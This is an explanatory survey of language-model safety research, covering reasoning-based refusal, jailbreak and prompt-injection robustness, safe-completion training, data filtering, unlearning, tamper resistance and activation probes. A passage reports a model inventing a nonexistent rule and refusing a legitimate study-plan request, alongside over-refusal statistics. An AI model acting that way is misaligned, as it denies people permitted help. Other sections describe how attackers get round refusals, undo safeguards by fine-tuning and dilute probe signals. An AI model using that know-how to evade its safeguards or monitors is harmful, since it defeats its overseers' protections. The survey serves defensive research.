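In its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without a chain of thought. On a set of difficult harmful requests, 92% of o1's answers were safe, compared with 71.3% of GPT-4o's. On XSTest, which measures over-refusal, o1 answered 94% of the harmless requests and GPT-4o answered 92.4%. When requests included images, o1 answered 96% of the harmless ones and GPT-4o answered only 48%, but o1 gave a slightly smaller share of safe answers (96%, compared with 99% for GPT-4o).

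Improving on both harmful and harmless requests is unusual, since most defences make a model better at handling one and worse at handling the other. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much deliberative alignment contributed.

Almost two months later, OpenAI (2025) published results from similar tests in the system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The StrongREJECT row gives a safety score for the 10% of jailbreaks that worked best on each request. The last row gives results from an online arena run by Gray Swan, where people attacked the models.

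| Test | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks, safety score out of 1 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Jailbreaks collected from human red-teamers, safety score out of 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Difficult harmful requests, safe answers | 80% | 93% | 90% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 88% | 95% | 88% |
| Arena, average attack success rate | 4.0% | 3.7% | 3.6% |

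The reasoning models scored almost twice as high as GPT-4o on StrongREJECT, a static collection, but were barely harder for people in the arena to jailbreak. Only the larger o1 did clearly better, at 1.9%. Mowshowitz had pointed out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed against models without deliberative alignment, whereas people in the arena could adapt. The arena also counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answer triggered OpenAI's content filter and contained harmful content or complete, usable steps. This strict definition may have kept all the rates low and hidden some differences.

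In a separate comparison, red-teamers and other raters judged the reasoning model o3-mini safer than GPT-4o between 73% and 83% of the time. This was partly because o3-mini refused 56% of the red-teamers' requests, compared with 34.2% for GPT-4o. OpenAI notes that not all of those requests deserved a refusal.

### Missing the request and misjudging the policy

Reasoning about safety can fail because the model doesn't recognise what the user is asking for, or because it does but misjudges how the policy applies. OpenAI tested o1 as a maths tutor instructed not to give away the answer to a problem, while users tried to trick it into doing so. It followed the instruction 95% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o. If a pupil retells the problem as a story about sharing apples, and the tutor solves it without noticing that it is the same problem, the tutor has failed to recognise the request.

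OpenAI found a real case of a model misjudging policy when it searched for misleading answers. A user wanted help with a study plan, apparently for a university application. The model interpreted the request correctly but reasoned in its chain of thought that helping would be cheating, and it refused. OpenAI has no such rule. Invented policies of this kind affected 91 of 102,443 answers, or 0.09%. The true number of misjudged refusals could be higher, because the search was designed to find deception.

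More reasoning gives a model more chances to recognize a disguised harmful request. It is less likely to help when the policy is vague, because a model can interpret a request correctly and still have no clear rule to apply.

### OpenAI's study of longer reasoning

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether attacks fail more often when a model reasons for longer and so uses more inference-time compute, the computation needed to produce an answer. They varied how much reasoning they asked o1-preview and o1-mini to do and how much effort they put into the attacks, for example by using longer prompts or more attempts. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what form an attack would take.

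Many of the tests used arithmetic problems. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked block of text, and the attacker could write almost anything inside the block. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply it by seven. One attack filled the block with worked examples giving the wrong answer. Longer blocks made the attack stronger, but for any block length, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the researchers planted instructions in a web page the model had to read.

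These tests are closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking, because the attacker controls only part of the prompt and the instructions state which part to ignore. On 60 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, combined with 35 existing jailbreaks, longer reasoning made the models substantially more robust. But when an attacking model could rewrite a request up to 25 times, learning from each failure, it consistently succeeded within a few attempts, however long the defending model reasoned.

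Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the policy. Many of the requests were for information with both harmless and harmful uses. Once the attacking model removed any sign of bad intent, answering might no longer have broken OpenAI's policy, but the automatic grader still counted the answer as harmful. They compare the policy to a law and the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't close a loophole in it.

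This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the answers were safe. If an answer helps someone do harm, the defence has failed even though the model followed its rules. If it doesn't, the grader overstated the failure rate. The published success rates don't separate these cases.

Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. If the attempts were independent, the chance of success on each attempt fell from about 9% to 4%. When the researchers tried each successful prompt at the other levels, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, with little difference between the top three levels.

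The benefit also varies between answers. At every level except the lowest, the 5% of answers with the most reasoning were more vulnerable on average than answers with a typical amount. Zaremba and colleagues think the model got stuck in unproductive loops. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less, which worked well against o1-mini but less well against o1-preview. Developers can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

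### Tests on open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model reached the budget, they made it answer, and if it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. QwQ-32B's resistance to prompt injection rose from about 35% to 75% as the budget increased. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3 8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

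Wu and colleagues also checked the reasoning for harmful content. By that measure, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer. Each token is another chance to reveal something harmful, so the risk accumulates as it does over repeated jailbreak attempts. If each token has at least a one in 10,000 chance of leaking harmful content, the chance of a leak is at least about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. The real risk per token isn't constant, since harmful content rose much less sharply than this, but extra visible text cannot make a leak less likely. The problem is worst for open models, whose users can read all of the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning helps, although Wu and colleagues warn that attackers may still extract it or exploit tools that the model uses while reasoning.

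Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, question whether models deliberate about safety at all. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using only the model's activations at the first token of its chain of thought. On four open models with up to about 20 billion parameters, the classifier gave a refused request a higher score than an answered one between 84% and 95% of the time. Refusal became predictable near the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

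An early signal could simply mean that many requests are easy to judge, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore cut chains of thought short at various points and generated eight answers from each. If q is the share of these answers that are refusals, their measure of how undecided the model remains is:

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when all the answers agree. Its average was below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning. A 95 to 5 split would give 0.19, so the outcome was nearly settled by then. Many chains of thought appeared to weigh refusing against complying, but about 74% of their changes of direction came when the outcome was nearly fixed.

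They also ran each model with its reasoning switched off. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same outcome either way, and reasoning didn't improve any model's responses to both harmful and harmless requests. Three of the models complied more often with both when reasoning, while the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, refused both more often. Existing methods for improving safety reasoning mostly increased over-refusal. This is strong evidence against the idea that any chain of thought makes a model safer, but the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may deliberate more.

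*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that adding a deep reasoning mode to standard models reduced safety under every attack tested. Wu and colleagues had found no significant loss of safety from longer reasoning when they looked only at final answers, but they extended the reasoning of models already trained to reason. Reasoning added to a model without that training may help it follow an attacker's instructions more than it helps it notice the harm.

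*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that some of these differences arise because reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked prompt resemble the model's training data, which lets the model combine things it already understands. Extra reasoning would therefore help most in models that are already fairly robust. The benefit that Zaremba and colleagues found fades when attackers can use gradients or images, but the paper finds that it can return if the model has trained on attacked data, even through light fine-tuning. If this is right, reasoning works better as a complement to adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

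A weaker model can also learn deliberative alignment from a stronger model's reasoning about the policy. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger teacher models gave fewer harmful answers on the training requests. It attributed the weaker model's remaining unsafe behaviour to the original model, before this training. This fits the view that fine-tuning suppresses harmful abilities rather than removing them.

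### Judging the answer instead of the intent

OpenAI continued to use deliberative alignment for o3 and o4-mini, according to the *o3 and o4 mini system card*. With GPT-5 in August 2025, it changed what the training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that a model trained to either comply or refuse relies too heavily on the apparent intent of the prompt. In one case, o3 refused a request that sounded malicious but gave the same information in full when the wording was neutral.

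Safe-completion training keeps the supervised stage of deliberative alignment but adds a middle option, in which the model gives general information and leaves out the details that would enable harm. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the product of a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A complete but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A blunt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a safe overview might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore gets the highest reward by helping as much as it safely can, even when it can't tell why the user is asking.

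Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. Human reviewers judged 87% of the refusal model's answers safe and 90% of the safe-completion model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. On 620 biology requests, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although those two models also differ in many other ways. The main test requests came from ordinary ChatGPT use, so these results are better evidence about requests with unclear intent than about attackers who keep adapting.

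### Tokens and delay

Adversarial training uses most of its extra compute before release, while reasoning uses extra compute for every answer. At 100 tokens per second, 100 reasoning tokens delay the answer by one second, and 16,000 delay it by 2 minutes and 40 seconds. Some of this extra compute and delay may be worthwhile anyway, because reasoning also improves answers to difficult harmless questions.

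Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more reasoning for high-stakes requests, since a developer can change the amount without retraining. The developer would need a way to identify those requests, perhaps a separate model that judges the conversation. Results from Ri and colleagues suggest that much of the extra reasoning would be wasted in current open models. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and the first fifth largely settles whether it will refuse, the other 1,600 tokens add 16 seconds at 100 tokens per second but rarely change that decision.

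## Removing harmful knowledge from the model

Refusal training, rerouting and reasoning about requests are all meant to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge it already has. If the model had never learned that knowledge, no rewording of the request could bring it out.

Removing harmful knowledge from a model would avoid adversarial training's search for attacks, since harmful answers should become unlikely for every prompt, including prompts nobody has thought of. Before training, developers can try data filtering, which removes documents on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. After training, they can try unlearning, which fine-tunes the model to lose what it knows about the subject.

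### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, when other public studies had used fewer than 2 billion. They wanted to keep out knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For safety they worked with a proxy, published science that is related to such weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Their pipeline has three steps:

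1. A language model lists key terms from 24,453 documents on the proxy subjects. A simple program then searches the training data for these terms and keeps every document that contains fewer than two of them.
2. A small classifier, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, reads each document that the keyword screen flagged. It estimates the probability that the document covers the proxy subjects, and the pipeline removes the document if that probability is above a threshold.
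3. The researchers train a new model from scratch on the remaining text.

The classifier is needed because keywords can also match harmless text. For example, a leaflet that tells people to cover their coughs may mention pathogens and transmission without containing any dangerous information.

The first phase of training used 500 billion tokens of general web text, and the second used 50 billion tokens of instructive and specialised text. The keyword screen flagged about 94 of every 1,000 documents in the second phase. The classifier cleared 44 of these, and the pipeline removed the other 50. The removal threshold was deliberately low, at a probability of about 1%. With the threshold at 50%, the pipeline removed only 20 in 1,000.

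The main experiments compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword screen flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. The experiments repeated a little of the filtered data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

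Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. O'Brien and colleagues estimate the compute for training as 8.32 operations per parameter per token:

$$8.32 \times (6.86 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{22}$$

The version of the filter that used the most compute, with the classifier in both phases, needed 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the number used to train the model. The share should be smaller for larger models. A model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times the compute to train on the same text, but filtering that text takes the same compute as before, so the filter's share would fall to about 0.08%. These figures assume that the developer was going to train a model anyway. A developer who wants to filter the data behind a finished model has to repeat the whole of training.

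### What the filtered models still knew

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual test for this kind of knowledge, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions, so they made two harder versions. The first leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second, the completion version, never shows the model the options together and scores each answer separately by how well the model predicts it.

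The table gives the results, with general ability averaged over four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Completion | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the completion version, every filtered model did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, filtering only about halved the lead over guessing, from 18 percentage points to 9 or 10. Some of the remaining lead may come from tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which the stricter selection would reduce but not eliminate.

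General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering improves a model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology. They had another model rewrite the proxy documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the results into the second phase of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-like text was enough to help the models exploit patterns in the questions, and that errors invented separately for each document did not form a coherent false belief.

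### Unlearning with RMU

Unlearning is much cheaper than retraining because it changes a model that already exists. The best-known method for dangerous knowledge is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with their benchmark. It uses a forget set F of documents on the dangerous subject and a retain set R of ordinary text. Let h(t) be the activations of the model in training at token t, at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) those of a frozen copy of the original. The loss is:

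$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|h(t) - c\,u\|^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|h(t) - h_0(t)\|^2\right]$$

Here u is a fixed random unit vector, c sets how far to push activations along it, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pulls every activation on dangerous text toward the same point, cu. The second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were.

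Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8), which has a length of 10. Two dangerous passages on different subjects might start at (2, 1) and (1, 3), with lengths of about 2.2 and 3.2. Training pulls both toward the target, unlike rerouting, which sets no common target. If both reached (6, 8), the later layers would receive the same vector for both passages and could not distinguish them. That vector would also be far longer than usual, and Li and colleagues found that later layers have trouble processing such large activations.

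On Yi 34B, an open chat model, RMU reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 30.7% on the biology questions and from 49.7% to 29.0% on the computer security questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%, and the model's MT-Bench score barely changed. Results on two other models were similar. But when Li and colleagues broke down a smaller model's MMLU results by subject, they found that accuracy had fallen sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the dangerous ones. RMU had removed introductory material that a student or a network administrator would want. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability.

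*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which further training recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that leading unlearning methods had supposedly removed. In other 2024 tests, the removal looked thorough. Classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations recovered the answers only slightly more often than guessing, and a long GCG search on two test prompts produced gibberish.

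Part of the reason may be that RMU changes little of the model. It adjusts only the chosen layer and the two before it. Any facts stored in the other layers would survive, so further training would only have to undo the misdirection, which is far less work than learning virology from the beginning.

### Filtering compared with circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with unfiltered ones that they had defended after training. One defence was circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's activations on harmful text, and the other combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture, so this is a fairer comparison than most.

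| Test of biothreat-related knowledge | Filtering | Circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no attack | Worse | Better |
| Completion, no attack | Slightly better | Slightly worse |
| Examples added to the prompt | Worse, but better than no defence | Better |
| GCG | Better on average | Worse on average |
| Altered activations | Better on completion | Better on multiple choice when combined with latent adversarial training |
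| Further training on dangerous subjects | Much better | Much worse |
| Further training on ordinary text | Knowledge stays low | Protection soon disappears |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Little protection | Substantial protection |

The defences all had similarly small effects on general ability. Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well against someone who can only write prompts. Filtering is therefore hard to justify for that purpose alone, since circuit breaking takes minutes on a finished model.

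The main difference was in tamper resistance, a model's ability to stay safe when someone alters its weights. O'Brien and colleagues further trained each model on two passes through the 24,453 proxy documents. Filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas earlier defences usually failed within several hundred steps. The researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over the defences they tested.

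Further training on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biological weapons was enough to undo circuit breaking. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. The filtered models' scores did not change, which makes sense because the articles contain little of what the filter removed.

An attack of 10,000 steps is modest. Its 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the model's original training data, and it took 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, and they expect good data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP documents and questions, which are a harmless proxy, cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous text would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much dangerous text an attacker would need.

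### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

Filtering training data leaves a model's ability to read and reason intact. O'Brien and colleagues tested how much this matters with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract. Filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstract, and models with both defences also resisted this attack. Combining the two also worked better than either alone against some other attacks. However, no combination withstood an attack that trained the model further and then supplied the abstract with each question.

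One reply, which O'Brien and colleagues make about search tools, is that anyone who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. This holds fairly well for a single fact in a single abstract, but less well for a task that requires finding 20 papers, working out which to trust and combining their methods, where much of the difficulty comes after the search. Models increasingly work as agents that can do this kind of research themselves, so what they have memorised matters less than it did when they answered from memory alone. A model that filtering has kept from learning a procedure could still help someone reconstruct it from published work.

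A developer that keeps its weights private can make some use of this weakness. It could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it has vetted, such as vaccine researchers.

### Choosing what to filter

In August 2025 Anthropic reported a filtering experiment with a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of detecting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons so that they could remove it. The methods ranged from a list of dangerous names to a large model with written instructions. They chose a small fine-tuned classifier that needed little enough compute to run on the whole training set. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same amount of unfiltered data.

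At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction relative to guessing, because the lead over the 25% expected from guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores did not fall significantly on tests of prose, code, mathematics, science or general knowledge. The unfiltered model had so little harmful knowledge that the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a highly capable model. By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved a 50% reduction on its multiple-choice questions, though the questions and models differed. Chen and colleagues left resistance to further training for future work.

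Detection was hard to evaluate. The large model with written instructions was the most accurate detector on synthetic test documents, but when it checked the small classifier's choices, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's score on the weapons questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that what counts as harmful is easier to learn from examples than to define in a prompt.

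Both experiments removed whole documents, which wastes harmless text and can miss dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to remove the model's knowledge of it while preserving its knowledge of biology. In an article about growing vegetables in water, for example, they marked a passage on foodborne illness but not the text about gardening.

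To label the tokens, they took 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder, a kind of network also used for steering. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Running this over all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier to label the rest.

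They tested two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but never learns to predict them. With m = 0 for a medical token and m = 1 for any other, the training loss is:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. This hides more than loss masking does, but loss masking keeps the surrounding text coherent.

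The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text after token removal about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in unrelated subjects.

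Rathi and Radford also measured how much further training on medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. A document-filtered model needed about 1.5 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, a loss-masked model 3 times as many and a token-removed model 13 times as many. Document filtering therefore did only slightly better than unlearning, whereas its advantage over circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance* was much larger. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures, so it is hard to know which result better predicts what would happen with a leading model. With every method, larger models needed less further training relative to their original training, and this decline was steepest for RMU.

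In these tests, token removal made it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about the removed subject. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to recognise that a subject is unfamiliar. That is enough for a blanket refusal, but the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily teach them to answer questions about one and refuse questions about another.

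### Which harms it suits

Removing knowledge works best when the harm depends on specific facts that appear in few documents and have few other uses. Some technical details of weapons production fit this description, such as the right temperature or strain. A model can't easily infer these details from general text, and few people need to know them.

Filtering the training data may do little to prevent manipulative or abusive writing. To write a manipulative letter, a model needs to write well and understand what people care about, and it can learn some of that from almost every novel, advertisement and personal email in the training data. Removing every manual on manipulation could therefore leave the ability almost intact. Writing insults takes even less specialised knowledge.

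O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities, tendencies such as using toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests. They cite two studies in which filtering out toxic or otherwise harmful text sometimes made models less robust to attacks, apparently because models need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. They also tested filtered models from one of these studies and found no consistent gain in resistance to further training. To explain this, they hypothesise that a propensity can emerge without any precise facts, whereas detailed scientific knowledge comes only from a small part of the data.

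In computer security, harmful knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. Much of an attacker's skill is ordinary programming, which no developer would remove from a coding assistant, and defenders need to understand the same weaknesses that attackers exploit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning this material may harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, the original.

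In biology, too, it can be hard to decide how much to remove. A capable model may be able to work out some of the missing facts from related science, but removing that science as well would make the model less useful to doctors and researchers. The published tests mostly measure factual recall in small models, so they don't show how broad a filter would have to be for a model that reasons well.

### Models with public weights

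The case for removing harmful knowledge is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights, since users can then leave out filters and monitoring and train away refusals. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, as the University of Oxford (2025) noted when announcing *Deep Ignorance*, so the developer can't correct a mistake. *TamperBench* (2026) puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones, so dangerous abilities in closed models are likely to reach open ones soon afterwards.

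Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies have the resources for this work but are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mention filtering explain precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

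Claims of tamper resistance are also hard to compare, because studies use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* addresses this by running the same nine tampering attacks on 21 open models, including some with added defences. Such a test matters more for open models than for closed ones, because developers have to judge before release how much further training a safeguard will withstand.

For a closed model, filtering the training data is more of a backup. The developer can block harmful exchanges and decide who gets access, which preserves more of the useful science than removing a subject for everyone. Those controls would be useless if someone stole the weights, but the thief would still have to supply whatever knowledge the developer had left out.

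## Reading activations with probes

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor it for harm without modifying it. Monitoring the activations takes the least extra computation, because the model already computes them to produce an answer. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations, without changing them as steering does, and estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. When the estimate is high, the developer can block the request, stop an answer partway or pass the conversation to a slower, more accurate check.

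Ri and colleagues used a probe to predict refusals from the first token of a model's reasoning. Probes might detect jailbreaks if a disguised request still produces recognisable activations once the model has processed its meaning. There is some evidence that it does, since models may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

### A linear probe and its cost

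The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. With h for the activations at one token, w for the weights and b for a constant, the probability of harm is:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The sum inside the brackets is the logit, which σ converts to a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose each token's activations are two numbers, w is (1.5, −1) and b is −1. A token with activations (2, 1) has a logit of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and a probability of 0.73. A token with activations (0.5, 1) has a logit of −1.25 and a probability of 0.22. To train the probe, the developer runs labelled harmful and harmless text through the model and adjusts only w and b.

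In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they guarded. The following year, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, worked out the cost for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation:

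$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000 \text{ operations per token}$$

A separate classifier has to process the text from the beginning, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For a small classifier with 4 billion parameters, that is about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many as the probe uses.

Prompted probing uses a little more compute to get a clearer signal. The developer adds a prompt about the task, and the probe reads the activations that follow. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, recommend this when there is enough compute for the extra text. Otherwise, they prefer probes that read sparse autoencoder features to probes that read raw activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, skipped training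 and picked out individual neurons by looking at what makes them fire. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### From token scores to one decision

A probe scores every token, but the developer needs one decision about the whole prompt. The obvious method is to average the scores:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

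Suppose a probe scores each token and flags any input whose average score is above 0. Harmless tokens score −1, and each token in a 200-token harmful passage scores 5. With 100 harmless tokens around the passage, the average is (1,000 − 100)/300 = 3, so the probe flags the input. If the same passage is part of a million-token input, such as a large collection of code, the average is (1,000 − 999,800)/1,000,000, or about −0.999, which is almost the same as the −1 for an input with no harmful passage. Each harmful token would have to score about 5,000 to bring the average above 0.

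An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and learns which tokens deserve weight. In the version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested, a small network first turns each activation h into a shorter vector u. Each of K "heads" then has a vector q that sets the weights and a vector v that sets the scores:

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_{j} \exp(q_k \cdot u_j)\,(v_k \cdot u_j)}{\sum_{j} \exp(q_k \cdot u_j)}$$

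Suppose a probe has one head, and q · u is 5 for harmful tokens and 0 for harmless ones, which gives them weights of e⁵ ≈ 148 and 1. In the 300-token prompt, the harmful tokens have 99.7% of the total weight and the score is 4.98. In the million-token input, they have only about 3%, and the score is −0.83. Training on short examples doesn't correct this, because the probe already does nearly perfectly on them, so training does little to make the weights more extreme.

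Taking the highest token score avoids the dilution, since harmless tokens can't lower a maximum. Kramár and colleagues' version, MultiMax, adds up the highest score from each head. But a single odd token can cause a false positive, and this is more likely in long inputs. If one harmless token in 10 million scores high by accident, the chance of a false positive is 0.01% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens but about 9.5% for a prompt of a million.

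A rolling mean is a compromise between the average and the maximum. It averages the scores within a short window, moves the window along the text and takes the highest result. With a window of ten tokens, one stray token at 5 among nine at −1 averages −0.4, which is below the threshold, while a window inside the harmful passage averages 5. Kramár and colleagues combined this with attention weights. For one head, with α<sub>j</sub> for the weight of token j and s<sub>j</sub> for its score, the result is:

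$$f_{\text{roll}} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

### Judging an answer as it streams

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a probe that checks answers has to decide at every token whether to stop the answer. This complicates training because the labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless introduction, and one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The introduction is then labeled "harmful" once and "harmless" once. An ordinary loss pushes the probe toward a probability of 0.5 throughout the introduction, although nothing in it is harmful.

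Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They smoothed the logits by averaging each one with those of the 15 tokens before it, so that an isolated spike would not trigger the probe. They also weighted the loss toward the tokens with the highest smoothed logits. With z̄<sub>t</sub> for the smoothed logit at token t, y for the label of the exchange (1 if harmful, 0 if not) and BCE for binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, the training loss is:

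$$L = \sum_t a_t \,\text{BCE}\left(y,\, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\right), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest logits. If the probe gives the introduction of the harmful exchange a logit of −4 and the instructions a logit of 3, each token in the instructions has e⁷, or about 1,100, times the weight of a token in the introduction. Low logits on the introduction therefore barely increase the loss, as long as the instructions get high logits.

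In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalises false alarms heavily. If one stretch has a logit of 3 and the rest is at −4, that stretch carries most of the weight, and its loss is log(1 + e³) ≈ 3.05, compared with about 0.02 at −4. This matches how the probe is used, since one alarm blocks the rest of the answer. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would have wrongly penalised confident predictions that the introduction was harmless.

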